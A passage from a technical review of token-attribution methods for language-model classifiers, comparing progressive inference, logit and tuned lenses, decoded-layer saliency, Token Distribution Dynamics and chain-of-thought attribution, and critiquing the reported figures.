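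Among the methods that need at most one extra pass, SP-PI did best on five of the seven datasets in each study. GAE beat it on SST-2, and last-layer attention beat it on AG News. SP-PI also came close to Kernel SHAP. Its mean activation area over the seven datasets was 0.845, compared with 0.851 for Kernel SHAP, and its mean inverse area was 0.569, compared with 0.557. SP-PI needs no extra passes, so this may be the most useful result in the experiment for anyone who has to explain many predictions with little compute.

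Kariyappa and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval for each average area, ranging from ±0.007 to ±0.035. They say the intervals are narrower than the improvements, which is true for most datasets but not for AG News or Twitter finance. On AG News, the activation area is 0.867 ± 0.019 for MP-PI and 0.855 ± 0.022 for last-layer attention. On Twitter finance, the inverse area is 0.684 ± 0.035 for MP-PI and 0.709 ± 0.033 for Kernel SHAP. The intervals for MP-PI and the best existing method overlap on these two datasets in both studies, and on IMDB in the activation study.

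Two methods can differ in quality even if their intervals overlap. Because all nine methods explained the same texts, an interval for the per-text difference between two methods would be a more sensitive test, but the paper doesn't report one. The intervals also don't account for variation from retraining the classifier.

SP-PI clearly outperforms the other low-compute methods on IMDB, Twitter sentiment and Twitter emotion, with no overlap in either study. All three classifiers use the smallest GPT-2. On Twitter finance, SP-PI's activation area of 0.814 is practically the same as LRP's 0.811.

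The evidence for both SP-PI and MP-PI is therefore weakest on the two Llama-2 classifiers, the largest and newest models in the experiment. The reason could be the models or the texts, but the experiment can't separate these explanations because no dataset was used with both GPT-2 and Llama-2.

### The headline percentages

Kariyappa and colleagues report that MP-PI outperforms the best existing method, with an improvement of up to 10.3% in the activation study and a reduction of up to 57.5% in the inverse study. The first figure is correct and comes from TrueTeacher, where MP-PI's 0.921 is 10.3% higher than LRP's 0.835.

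The second figure, 57.5%, is wrong because it divides the drop by the new area instead of the old one. On Twitter emotion, the area falls from 0.337 with Kernel SHAP to 0.214 with MP-PI, a drop of 0.123. Reductions are normally measured as a share of the old value, which gives 36.5%. A 57.5% reduction would have brought the area down to 0.143.

The corrected 36.5% is still the largest gain in the inverse study. Both headline figures are gains on the best of seven datasets. The smallest gains are 1.1% in the activation study (IMDB) and 3.5% in the inverse study (Twitter finance).

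### A misclassified film review

One review in the IMDB data is of a film about Greyfriars Bobby, a Skye terrier from Edinburgh. The reviewer remembers seeing the "wonderful" Disney version as a child, then complains that the newer film cast a Westie as Bobby. The classifier labelled this negative review positive. To catch such a mistake, someone checking the label would want to see which sentences counted against "positive".

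Kariyappa and colleagues coloured the sentences of two misclassified reviews according to each method's scores for "positive". Last-layer attention and GAE marked no sentence as evidence against that class. Input times gradient, LRP and integrated gradients marked positive and negative sentences incorrectly. Only Kernel SHAP, SP-PI and MP-PI gave scores that matched the sentiment of each sentence.

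This agreement with human judgement is mostly evidence of plausibility and can't show which method is right about the model. The classifier got these reviews wrong, so it may have treated a complaint as praise, and a faithful explanation would then show that complaint as supporting "positive". SP-PI's colours give some independent information, since a negative score means the logit fell when the model processed that sentence. The classifier evidently responded to some of the complaints, but not strongly enough to change its answer.

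### Scores without a sign

For the activation and inverse studies, Kariyappa and colleagues used the L2 norm to compute token scores for LRP and input times gradient. Both methods first give each token a vector of contributions, one for each entry of its input vector. Adding these contributions gives a signed score, whereas the L2 norm is the vector's length and can't be negative. An unsigned score can't be used to identify words that oppose the class, which is what the inverse study is about.

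In the example review, the unsigned scores would be 1.5, 0.3, 2.5 and 0.5. The activation study would reveal "Dull" second instead of last, and the area would fall from 0.86 to 0.78. The inverse study would reveal "Dull" third instead of first, and the area would rise from 0.29 to 0.46.

They chose the norm over the signed version because it improved the results of both methods in both studies, which agrees with earlier work they cite. The norm probably helps input times gradient because normalisation makes a token's contributions nearly cancel, so their sum may be mostly noise. This explains less of the improvement for LRP, whose frozen weights are meant to prevent that cancellation. The paper doesn't give the areas for the signed versions, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

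Last-layer attention and GAE are also unsigned, so SP-PI was the only real method in its compute group that could rank opposing words below irrelevant ones. Its lead shows that it was the best low-compute option in the experiment, but some of that lead may come simply from its scores being signed. AttnLRP, which the comparison doesn't include, would be a stronger signed competitor. Arras and colleagues later found it more accurate than LRP with frozen weights on Llama 3.2.

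Methods with signed scores do not always do better than methods without them. On AG News, in both studies, integrated gradients did slightly worse than random scores even though its scores are signed. Last-layer attention, which is unsigned, did better there than every method except MP-PI. News stories may contain few words that count against their own topic, in which case ignoring the sign loses little.

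Combining token scores into sentence scores could also have hurt the unsigned methods on IMDB and TrueTeacher. When scores are never negative, summing them tends to give long sentences high totals whatever they contain. Averaging would avoid this, but the paper doesn't specify which it used.

### The same mask in the methods and the test

Kernel SHAP and MP-PI calculate their scores from texts in which "..." replaces the hidden features. Kariyappa and colleagues mention no other mask for the activation and inverse studies, so these apparently use "..." too. Using the same mask for scoring and testing gives the two methods an advantage over those that use gradients or attention.

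Suppose a classifier treats an ellipsis before "Wonderful" as a sign of sarcasm. The original review contains no ellipsis, so this effect played no part in the classifier's prediction. Kernel SHAP and MP-PI would still include it in the score of "Wonderful", and they would do better in the studies as a result, because the studies use the same ellipses. Repeating the studies with another mask, or with the hidden words deleted, would show how much this affects the results.

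MP-PI's lead over Kernel SHAP can't come from the mask, since both methods use it. If anything, the test suits Kernel SHAP better. Each point on the curves is the classifier's output at the end of a full-length masked text, which is what Kernel SHAP samples. Most of MP-PI's data come from earlier positions, where the model has not yet read the remaining ellipses. MP-PI's lead over Kernel SHAP is therefore more convincing than its lead over the gradient methods. SP-PI gets no help from the mask, because it runs the classifier only on the original text.

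The comparison between MP-PI and Kernel SHAP depends on the budget. With $2n$ runs, Kernel SHAP has only two observations for each score it has to estimate, and on AG News its activation area was hardly better than that of random scores (0.778 against 0.763). More runs would presumably improve it, and better sampling, such as the pairing of coalitions that Covert and Lee proposed, might also narrow the gap. Kariyappa and colleagues used eight times as many runs when they measured how similar Kernel SHAP's scores were to MP-PI's, but they didn't evaluate those scores in the two studies. The experiment therefore shows that MP-PI makes better use of a small budget, but not how many runs it saves.

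### Later comparisons

The main later test that includes progressive inference had methods explain a generated token instead of a predicted class. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) compares HETA with nine other methods on GPT-J, Phi-3, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-70B. HETA combines attention traced back from the target token, second derivatives of the model's output and the effect of masking each token. The result tables list only "Progressive Inference", which could mean SP-PI or MP-PI.

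One of their measures, Soft-NC, randomly blanks out token vectors, more often for tokens that a method rates as important, and measures how much the model's output changes. On a test where distracting sentences separate related words such as "Japan" and "Tokyo", the scores with Llama-3.1-70B were 1.20 for progressive inference, 1.55 for ReAGent, 0.13 for integrated gradients and 9.9 for HETA. With GPT-J, however, integrated gradients did better than progressive inference (1.87 against 1.35).

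A second test placed an irrelevant story excerpt before a science passage that contained the answer to a question, and measured how much of the attribution fell on the science passage. Progressive inference ranked fourth of ten methods on all four models, behind HETA, ReAGent and SEA-CoT.

These rankings deserve little weight because some of the numbers can't be right. Four methods, including progressive inference, have exactly the same six scores on Phi-3 as on Qwen2.5. The second test measures the share of the attribution on the evidence minus the share on the story, with the total scaled to one. HETA's scores are never negative, so its result can't exceed 1, yet Pramanik and colleagues report values from 4.25 to 5.10. Soft-NC itself also has a problem. Huang and Chan point out that a method's average score determines how many words the test removes, which can affect the result as much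 as the quality of the ranking.

Other recent studies test explanation methods on classification but leave out progressive inference. Han, Lee and Lee (2025), in *Contrast-CAT*, compared their method with eleven others based on attention, relevance propagation or internal activations. Their main experiments used BERT classifiers on four datasets, including SST-2 and IMDB. They removed tokens from the full text, both most important first and least important first, which is close to running the activation and inverse studies backwards. Huang and Chan included classification tasks in their tests on Llama 3.1 and Mistral, with Value Zeroing as the perturbation method. The survey *Towards Transparent AI* describes SP-PI and MP-PI and restates the limitations their inventors listed. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the seven-classifier comparison on models newer than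 Llama-2.

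## Reading label words at earlier positions and earlier layers

Kariyappa and colleagues' seven classifiers all had an added classification head, but a prompted language model can classify a text without one. For example, one can put "It was" after a film review and compare the model's probabilities for "great" and "terrible" as the next word. The output layer then serves as the classification head. Some explanation methods apply this output layer to earlier layers of the network to show how the prediction develops from layer to layer. Others apply it at earlier positions in the text to show how the prediction changes as the model reads more words.

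### The logit lens and the tuned lens

Every layer of a transformer adds its result to the vector it receives. Write $h^{(l)}$ for the hidden vector at some position after layer $l$, and $F_k$ for what layer $k$ adds. The last-layer vector is then

$$h^{(L)} = h^{(l)} + \sum_{k=l+1}^{L} F_k.$$

The model normalises this vector and multiplies it by the output matrix $U$ to get the logits. The logit lens, a technique from 2020, leaves out the sum, as if the remaining layers added nothing:

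$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h^{(l)}) = U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h^{(l)}).$$

This gives an intermediate-layer prediction, one of the L cells in the grid of positions and layers. For a classifier with an added head, the head would replace $U$.

The lens works fairly well on GPT-2, where its predictions steadily approach the final one from layer to layer. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that it does much worse on several other models. In BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the top prediction in more than half of the layers was often just the input token at that position. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens also favoured some words regardless of the text. Averaged over many texts, its word probabilities differed from the final layer's by about 4 to 5 bits for most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of a small and a large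 Pythia model differed by only 0.0068 bits.

A bias like this could easily mislead someone comparing label words. If the lens favours "great" at layer 6 for every review, we learn nothing about a particular review from a positive reading there.

Suppose that hidden vectors have two entries and there is no normalisation. The lead of "great" over "terrible" is the first entry of the last-layer vector. For every text, the layers after layer 6 move the second entry into the first place and add 0.5. If the vector after layer 6 is (0, 3), the final lead is 3.5. The logit lens gives a lead of 0 at layer 6 because it uses only the first entry, although the second entry already contains the sentiment.

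The tuned lens learns a correction for each layer, consisting of a matrix $M_l$ and a vector $c_l$:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_l(h^{(l)}) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(M_l h^{(l)} + c_l).$$

In the example, $M_6$ would move the second entry into the first place and $c_6$ would add 0.5, giving the correct lead of 3.5. Belrose and colleagues train the corrections to bring the lens's output as close as possible to the model's final output. They don't use the true next word as the target, because the lens might learn to predict it from information that the model doesn't use. They leave $U$ fixed, which keeps the correction small. For the smallest GPT-2, each $M_l$ has about 590,000 entries, while a new output matrix for each layer would have nearly 39 million.

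In tests on models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted the next word better than the logit lens and had much less bias. On Vicuna 13B, a fine-tuned version of LLaMA 13B, a lens trained on LLaMA worked nearly as well as one trained on Vicuna. Someone who fine-tunes a model to write labels might therefore be able to reuse an existing lens for the base model. The models tested are old, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives much the same account. It describes the plain logit lens as informative in roughly the last third of the network and the tuned lens as necessary for the earlier layers.

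### What the layers can't tell us

Reading the label words at each layer can show where in the model a decision forms. Suppose that at the last position of the prompt, the lead of "great" over "terrible" is 0 before the first layer, 0.3 after layer 4, 2.1 after layer 8 and 1.2 after layer 12. Layers 5 to 8 then produce most of the positive lean, and the last four layers reduce it. Belrose and colleagues found that examples a model needs many training steps to learn also tend to be classified in later layers. They also found that the sequence of predictions across layers can be used to detect prompt injections (text that tries to override the user's instructions), often with near-perfect accuracy.

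The timing depends on the lens, however. In the two-entry example, the sentiment is readable with the tuned lens at layer 6, but with the logit lens only after a later layer has moved it. The tuned lens shows that a simple transformation can extract the information, but not that the model uses it. Belrose and colleagues checked this by removing the directions in the hidden vectors that most affected the lens, and found that these also tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's output.

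These layer readings do not identify which word is responsible. The changes between layers in the example, +0.3, +1.8 and −0.9, add up to 1.2, just as SP-PI's scores add up to the final logit, but each change belongs to a group of layers rather than a word. The rise of 1.8 could come from attention to "Wonderful" in the review, or from a feedforward step processing information that layer 3 had collected from several words. A different review could also produce the same four readings.

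Applying the lens at every position doesn't show which word caused the rise between layers 4 and 8, because the vector at "Wonderful" also contains information from "Dull". One still has to attribute the rise to the input, for example by removing a word and checking whether the rise disappears.

### Saliency maps from decoded layers

Hou and Castanon (2023), in *Decoding Layer Saliency in Language Transformers*, combine a decoded layer with gradients to get scores for words. They start with a gradient score for each position at a chosen layer $l$:

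$$\alpha_i = h_i^{(l)} \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial h_i^{(l)}}.$$

This is input times gradient, computed at layer $l$ instead of at the input. It starts at a later layer because earlier layers deal mostly with word order and syntax, which may add noise to an explanation of the class. But by layer $l$ the vector at a position no longer represents just one word, so $\alpha_i$ can't simply be assigned to the word at position $i$.

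They therefore apply the model's language-model head to each vector, which gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and keep the probabilities of the tokens that occur in the text. If $D_{ji}$ is the probability of token $j$ at position $i$, the score of token $j$ is

$$s_j = \max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_i D_{ji}\,\alpha_i\Bigr).$$

For example, suppose the position of "Wonderful" has a gradient score of 2 and decodes to "Wonderful" with probability 0.7 and "ending" with probability 0.2. The position of "ending" has a score of 1 and decodes to "ending" with probability 0.5 and "Wonderful" with probability 0.4. If no other position contributes, "Wonderful" gets 0.7 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.8, and "ending" gets 0.2 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.9. The method requires no extra training and only one backward pass.

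All the tests used RoBERTa, an encoder. The table gives the area under the accuracy curve when the most important tokens are revealed first (higher is better) and when they are hidden first (lower is better).

| Method | SST-2, revealing | SST-2, hiding | AG News, revealing | AG News, hiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.748 | 0.770 | 0.829 | 0.841 |
| Gradient score at the input | 0.797 | 0.713 | 0.853 | 0.804 |
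| Integrated gradients | 0.804 | 0.756 | 0.897 | 0.661 |
| Shapley values from 25 sampled orders | – | – | **0.905** | **0.567** |
| Decoded layer (7 for SST-2, 6 for AG News) | **0.867** | **0.609** | 0.895 | 0.739 |

The second and last rows are the fairest comparison, because they use the same model and the same kind of gradient score. Decoding a middle layer improved all four results. The lead over integrated gradients on SST-2 is less certain, because the integrated gradients scores came from a larger version of RoBERTa. On AG News, the Shapley values were clearly better in the hiding test, although they required far more computation.

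The reported results also make the method look somewhat better than it is, because Hou and Castanon tried every layer and reported the best ones, judged by these same tests. Layer 8 was among the best for AG News, but its hiding score of 0.782 was much worse than layer 6's 0.739. Someone with a new classifier would first have to find a good layer.

They also counted how many of the 50 top-scoring tokens for one class were among the top 50 for another. The World and Sports classes of AG News shared 20 tokens when scored by sampled Shapley values, including "yesterday" and "Reuters", and none when scored by the decoded layer. Readers will probably find the decoded layer's lists more plausible, but they are not necessarily more faithful. "Reuters" may well affect a classifier's predictions for several classes, and a faithful explanation should then include it in each.

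The method would need a change to work on a decoder. RoBERTa's head was trained to recover the token at its own position, so decoding the position of "Wonderful" mostly gives "Wonderful". A decoder's output layer was trained to predict the next token, so it would decode the same position as "ending" or another likely next token, and the method would credit the wrong word or one that isn't in the review. One could train a separate layer to recover the input tokens, but Hou and Castanon did not test this.

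### Token Distribution Dynamics

Token Distribution Dynamics (TDD), which Feng and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies the output layer at earlier positions. Pramanik and colleagues describe it as a use of the logit lens, but its scores come only from the last layer. Feng and colleagues decoded every layer and position in five decoders, found that the predictions converge fairly steadily towards the last layer, and concluded that the last layer is enough.

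TDD explains why a model prefers a target word $w_t$ to an alternative $w_a$. Write $v(i{:}j)$ for the probability of the target minus that of the alternative after the model has processed only tokens $i$ to $j$, with $v = 0$ for no text. For a prompt of $n$ tokens, the forward and backward scores are

$$c_i^{\text{fwd}} = v(1{:}i) - v(1{:}i{-}1), \qquad c_i^{\text{bwd}} = v(i{:}n) - v(i{+}1{:}n).$$

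The bidirectional score is the sum of the forward and backward scores. The forward scores, like SP-PI's, need one run of the model, and the backward scores need one run for each token.

In the middle of a review, the output layer predicts the review's next word instead of a label, which is a problem for the forward variant but not for SP-PI. Feng and colleagues use the example "This design is quite novel and fantastic. I really", where the model continues with "like" rather than "hate". Both verbs are very unlikely after "is" or "novel", so the difference between their probabilities there is a poor measure of the effect of these words. The backward variant starts from "really" and then "I really", so a verb is a natural continuation in nearly every run.

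The same thing happens in the example review when "It was" follows it. The table shows the probability of "great" minus the probability of "terrible", using invented values, and treats each full stop as part of the word before it.

| Token | Lead after reading up to here | Forward score | Lead when the text starts here | Backward score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dull | −0.001 | −0.001 | 0.20 | −0.13 |
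| start. | 0.000 | +0.001 | 0.33 | −0.02 |
| Wonderful | 0.001 | +0.001 | 0.35 | +0.31 |
| ending. | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.04 | +0.01 |
| It | 0.000 | −0.001 | 0.03 | +0.01 |
| was | 0.200 | +0.200 | 0.02 | +0.02 |

Both sets of scores add up to 0.20, but the forward variant assigns all of it to "was". Moving the question to the front of the prompt would not help, because the model would still be predicting the next word of the review until the review ended.

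A better solution is to put "It was" after every prefix and read the label words there. This takes fairly little computation because the causal mask lets one store the vectors for the review and compute only the two added words each time. A 200-word review requires processing 400 extra words, about as much work as two more runs. The scores would then be differences between real classifications of prefixes, as SP-PI's are.

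### Two orders out of many

With two tokens, the bidirectional score is exactly twice the Shapley value. The first token's forward score is $v(1)$, its effect when it arrives first. Its backward score is $v(12) - v(2)$, its effect when it arrives second. Therefore

$$c_1^{\text{fwd}} + c_1^{\text{bwd}} = v(1) + v(12) - v(2) = 2\phi_1,$$

since the Shapley value $\phi_1$ is the average of these two effects. The same holds for the second token, with the roles of the two variants exchanged. This is why the sum came out right for "not good".

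Three tokens can be added in six orders, and TDD still uses only two of them. This affects the middle token most. Its Shapley value gives a weight of one third to its effect when it is added first and one third to its effect when it is added last. TDD measures neither effect, because it always adds the middle token second.

Suppose a text contains the words "superb", "wonderful" and "excellent", in that order, and any one of them raises the lead from 0 to 0.6, while adding the others changes nothing. Each word then has a Shapley value of 0.2. The forward variant gives the full 0.6 to "superb", and the backward variant gives it to "excellent". Half of the bidirectional score is therefore 0.3 for "superb", 0.3 for "excellent" and 0 for "wonderful". In a long review that repeats its verdict, the first and last statements of the verdict would share most of the credit.

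### Tests on grammatical prompts

Feng and colleagues tested the variants on 11 sets of prompts from BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical point. For example, for the prompt "Amanda was respected by some", the target is "waitresses" and the alternative is "picture". The insertion test starts with every token replaced by a space and restores the tokens in steps of 20%, most important first. The deletion test starts with the full prompt and blanks out the most important tokens first. Both tests measure the target's probability when the target and the alternative are the only options, so 50% means no preference.

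They confusingly call the deletion result "sufficiency". Other papers use that word for keeping only the important tokens, and use "comprehensiveness" for removing them. Here a low deletion score is good because it means deleting the important tokens removed the preference.

| | GPT-2 | GPT-J | BLOOM | Pythia | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Insertion (%), higher is better* | | | | | |
| Best gradient method | 64.71 | 64.89 | 65.18 | 64.59 | 59.95 |
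| TDD-forward | 67.28 | 68.71 | 67.75 | 67.10 | 62.80 |
| TDD-backward | **70.46** | 70.61 | 70.20 | **71.29** | 63.71 |
| TDD-bidirectional | 69.95 | **71.05** | **70.22** | 70.58 | **65.51** |
| *Deletion (%), lower is better* | | | | | |
| Best gradient method | 60.53 | 60.32 | 60.84 | 59.94 | 57.11 |
| TDD-forward | 57.60 | 55.11 | 57.13 | 56.81 | 52.69 |
| TDD-backward | **54.20** | 54.08 | **55.07** | **52.67** | 53.22 |
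| TDD-bidirectional | 55.22 | **53.31** | 55.39 | 53.38 | **52.04** |

These models have 6 to 7 billion parameters, except for GPT-2 large. All three variants beat the gradient methods on every model. In these short prompts, adding the forward scores to the backward ones did not reliably improve on the backward scores alone.

The forward variant nearly always did badly on one kind of sentence, which the averages don't show. In prompts such as "The sketch of those trucks", the target is "hasn't" and the alternative is "haven't". Forward insertion scores on the five models were between 48.89 and 54.60, while backward scores were between 59.49 and 66.56. Even attention rollout beat the forward variant on all five models, perhaps because rollout's bias towards early tokens suits sentences whose subject is near the beginning.

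This is probably again because most positions are not followed by a verb. After "The sketch", the model gives "hasn't" some probability, so "sketch" gets a positive score. A verb can't follow "of", so the singular verb's lead drops to zero and "of" gets an equally large negative score. The lead recovers at "trucks", which therefore gets a positive score even though a plural noun should count against a singular verb.

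The backward variant's greater accuracy requires more computation. On Llama 2, the forward scores took 0.14 seconds per prompt, the gradient methods 0.60 and the backward scores 0.91. These prompts have only a few words, and the gap would grow with length because a 200-word review needs 200 backward runs. Which variant is more accurate may also depend on the model. On OPT-30B, the largest model in the paper, the forward variant beat the backward one on both insertion (67.24 against 66.40) and deletion (51.04 against 51.88).

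Only Pramanik and colleagues report results on newer models, and those results are erratic. On their Soft-NC measure with GPT-J, TDD-backward came second of ten methods on questions about stories and last on biographies. With Llama-3.1-70B, it scored −0.02 on the distractor test, far below progressive inference. Errors in the paper's numbers make it hard to learn anything from these results.

Their objection that TDD confuses correlation with causation seems too strong. Each backward score is the difference between the model's outputs on two texts that differ by one token, so it measures a real effect of adding that token, though this may differ from the effect of removing the token from the full prompt.

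They also object that the scores depend on the choice of alternative. Feng and colleagues regard this as an advantage, since "some" explains why the model prefers "waitresses" to "waitress", while "respected" explains why it prefers "waitresses" to "pictures". A classifier's classes largely determine the alternative anyway. Leaving out the alternative lowered GPT-2's forward insertion score only from 67.28 to 66.55.

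### Tests on labels and on toxic prompts

In the experiment closest to text classification, Feng and colleagues used GPT-2 without a classification head. They added "It was" to the end of SST-2 reviews and "This topic is about" to the end of AG News stories. Each class had a list of label words, and they summed the probabilities of the words in each list. The target was the correct class, and the label words for the other classes were the alternatives.

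| | SST-2, insertion | SST-2, deletion | AG News, insertion | AG News, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best gradient method | 56.27 | 56.46 | 66.34 | 57.99 |
| TDD-bidirectional | **63.30** | **49.65** | **69.48** | **52.81** |

The insertion lead on SST-2 is about 7 points, larger than any of the bidirectional variant's insertion leads on the grammatical prompts. But this experiment used a single 2019 model and tested only the bidirectional variant. It doesn't show how well the forward variant works on label words, which someone with little compute would want to know.

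Feng and colleagues also applied the method to making generated text less toxic. They took 1,225 prompts known to produce toxic continuations and used a list of toxic words as the target. They ranked the tokens by bidirectional score, replaced the top 15% with spaces, and let GPT-2 continue the prompt. An automatic toxicity rating of the continuations fell from 0.49 to 0.20, compared with 0.24 when the best gradient method chose the tokens.

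Blanking out random tokens also lowered the rating, to 0.31. So about 0.18 of the total 0.29 drop would have happened without any explanation method. TDD's choice of tokens accounts for the other 0.11, which is still nearly three times its lead over the gradient method.

The corresponding experiment on sentiment gives weaker evidence. Replacing the top-scoring token of a neutral prompt with the word "negative" raised the share of negative continuations from 48% to 87%, but replacing a random token raised it to 81%. Most of the effect evidently came from inserting the word "negative".

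### When the model writes its reasoning first

Many current models write some reasoning before they give a label. A model might respond to the example review with "The reviewer enjoyed the ending" and then "Positive". An ordinary attribution of "Positive" might assign most of the credit to the model's sentence and very little to the review, because the label depends on the review mainly through that sentence.

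Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, follow the influence back through the generated text. Their method, CAGE, first uses an existing attribution method to score how much each generated sentence depends on every earlier sentence, whether from the prompt or from the model. It sets negative scores to zero and scales the rest so that the scores for each generated sentence add up to one. If $A$ is the matrix of these scores, the total influence is

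$$A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}.$$

The first term is direct influence, the second is influence that passes through one intermediate sentence, and so on. The series has finitely many terms because a sentence can influence only later sentences.

Suppose the model's sentence about the ending depends 20% on "Dull start." and 80% on "Wonderful ending." The label depends 10% on each of these two sentences and 80% on the model's sentence.

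| | Direct | Through the model's sentence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dull start. | 0.10 | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 | 0.26 |
| Wonderful ending. | 0.10 | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 0.74 |

Based on the totals, the second sentence of the review mattered almost three times as much as the first, although the two look equally important from the direct scores alone.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five attribution methods on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The tasks were arithmetic problems, multi-step questions, and prompts asking the model to list some of the facts it was given. In all 120 comparisons, removing the highest-scoring prompt sentences first lowered the probability of the model's output faster with CAGE than with direct scores. The average improvement was 16% on arithmetic and 11% on the other tasks, although some gains were tiny (0.185 to 0.184 in one case).

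On the arithmetic problems, they also added irrelevant sentences and measured how many of the relevant sentences received a roughly equal share of the credit. CAGE did better in 17 of 20 comparisons. This second test is less convincing because it assumes that a good explanation spreads credit evenly. Passing influence through several sentences may even out the credit whether or not the model depended on them equally.

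CAGE sets negative scores to zero, which is a serious drawback for classification because it can't show when text such as "Dull start." makes "Positive" less likely. Walker and Ewetz tried keeping the negative scores and leaving out the scaling, but products of negative numbers then changed sign from step to step, and some values became very large. In a test with Qwen 3 8B, the area under the deletion curve (lower is better) was 0.186 for standard CAGE, 0.214 without the two restrictions and about 0.24 for direct scores.

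The CAGE paper did not test label classification. A model that writes only a label produces no intermediate sentences, so CAGE gives the same result as direct attribution, except that it scales the scores and drops the negative ones.

*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues at IBM, 2026) introduces AttriCoT, a method that does keep the sign. AttriCoT removes each sentence of the input and each reasoning step in turn, and measures how the log-probability of every later step changes. The causal mask helps here too, because one run on the shortened text gives the probabilities of all its tokens. A review of five sentences with ten steps of reasoning and answer therefore takes only 15 runs besides the original.

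The method then fits a linear equation for each generated step, with one coefficient for each earlier sentence or step. If the method removes only one unit at a time and doesn't penalize large coefficients, each coefficient is the drop in log-probability when that unit is missing. Removing pairs of units as well makes the equations more useful.

Wei and colleagues tested AttriCoT on four reasoning models with 8 to 14 billion parameters and five datasets, mostly of mathematics, science and logic questions. AttriCoT was consistently more faithful than an earlier method that masks one sentence at a time, and on grade-school arithmetic it was more faithful by up to 15–30%, depending on the model.

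AttriCoT keeps the remaining text fixed when it deletes a sentence. If the model has already written "The reviewer enjoyed the ending", deleting "Wonderful ending." from the review may hardly change the probability of "Positive". The review sentence then gets a low score for the label and a high one for the reasoning step, so one has to follow the links from the review sentence to the reasoning step and from there to the label to see its influence. Generating new reasoning after each deletion would capture the whole effect at once, but it takes much more computation.

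Two more recent methods also follow such links. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) adds up direct and indirect paths through the reasoning of models that process images and text. *Tokengeist* (2026) works backwards through conversations, where the model's replies may summarise earlier ones. On four models, direct attribution found only 11–38% of a statement's original sources, while tracing back turn by turn found 82–94%.

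## Whether predictions on unfinished texts mean anything, and training them to

Most developers train an added classification head only at the last token of complete texts, so training doesn't correct bad predictions at earlier tokens. Kariyappa and colleagues don't mention training their classifiers on unfinished texts, and they list as a limitation that their methods assume masked texts are valid inputs.

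### Accuracy on the first few words

Maystre and colleagues, at the software company UiPath, measured how inaccurate predictions on unfinished texts can be. They fine-tuned OPT-125M, a small decoder from 2022, on medical abstracts (OHSUMED, 23 topics), newsgroup posts (20 groups), film reviews and news stories. Then they cut the test texts after 4 or 16 tokens. The table gives accuracy in percent, with results for the remedies described below in the last two columns.

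| Dataset | Tokens read | Always the commonest class | Trained at last token only | Separate model for each length | Trained on every prefix | Temporal consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OHSUMED | 4 | 16.0 | 16.7 | 24.5 | 30.5 | 33.7 |
| | 16 | 16.0 | 45.0 | 59.8 | 65.5 | 68.3 |
| | all | 16.0 | 80.6 | 80.6 | 81.1 | 81.8 |
| Newsgroups | 4 | 5.3 | 6.5 | 23.6 | 27.7 | 33.4 |
| | 16 | 5.3 | 9.4 | 47.3 | 40.1 | 44.7 |
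| | all | 5.3 | 87.9 | 87.9 | 89.0 | 88.5 |
| IMDB | 4 | 50.0 | 56.6 | 59.8 | 63.5 | 64.7 |
| | 16 | 50.0 | 68.4 | 73.3 | 74.7 | 75.7 |
| | all | 50.0 | 94.7 | 94.7 | 94.4 | 94.9 |
| AG News | 4 | 25.0 | 54.4 | 77.8 | 80.0 | 81.4 |
| | 16 | 25.0 | 78.3 | 91.8 | 92.6 | 93.0 |
| | all | 25.0 | 94.8 | 94.8 | 94.8 | 95.0 |

After four tokens of a medical abstract, the ordinary classifier was right 16.7% of the time, hardly better than always guessing the most common topic. Four tokens contain little information, but the ordinary classifier also couldn't use some of what was there, since the same model trained on every prefix reached 30.5%. There was a similar gap on AG News, where the ordinary classifier reached 78.3% after 16 tokens, against 92.6% with training on every prefix.

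Low accuracy on prefixes doesn't automatically ruin SP-PI, which scores each word by the change in the logit. An error that is the same at every position cancels in the subtraction. Errors that vary from one position to the next do not. Complete reviews usually end in a full stop, so a head trained at the last token has seen few other endings. Suppose that, as a result, it puts the "positive" logit 1 too low wherever the text breaks off without one. The example review would then come out like this:

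| Feature | Original logit | Original score | Logit with the error | Score with the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dull | −1.5 | −1.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| start. | −1.8 | −0.3 | −1.8 | +0.7 |
| Wonderful | 0.7 | +2.5 | −0.3 | +1.5 |
| ending. | 1.2 | +0.5 | 1.2 | +1.5 |

"Start" now looks like praise, although the final prediction is unchanged. With sentences as features, the scores would still be −1.8 and +3.0, because both sentences end in a full stop. Sentence features are therefore probably safer for a classifier trained only on complete texts.

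Newer and larger models may also handle unfinished texts better. *Two-dimensional early exit optimisation of LLM inference* (Hůla, Adamczyk and colleagues, 2026) attached small classifiers to every layer of Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2, Gemma 3n and Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The method reads a review sentence by sentence, uses more layers with each sentence, and stops once it has accumulated enough confidence in one class. With the language models left unchanged and an allowed accuracy loss of 2 or 4 percentage points, it was 1.4 to 2.3 times faster on the simpler sentiment tasks than the best possible exit by layer alone.

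These small classifiers learned from averages over complete reviews, so predictions on partial texts can evidently be useful without special training. But the method discards low-confidence predictions, while SP-PI has to use every prediction.

### Training on every prefix

The simplest remedy is to train the head at every position. For a text of $T$ tokens with class $y$, the loss becomes

$$\ell_{\text{every}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y \mid x_{\le t}),$$

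where $x_{\le t}$ is the prefix of $t$ tokens and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. Ordinary training keeps only the term for $t = T$. One forward pass gives all the terms.

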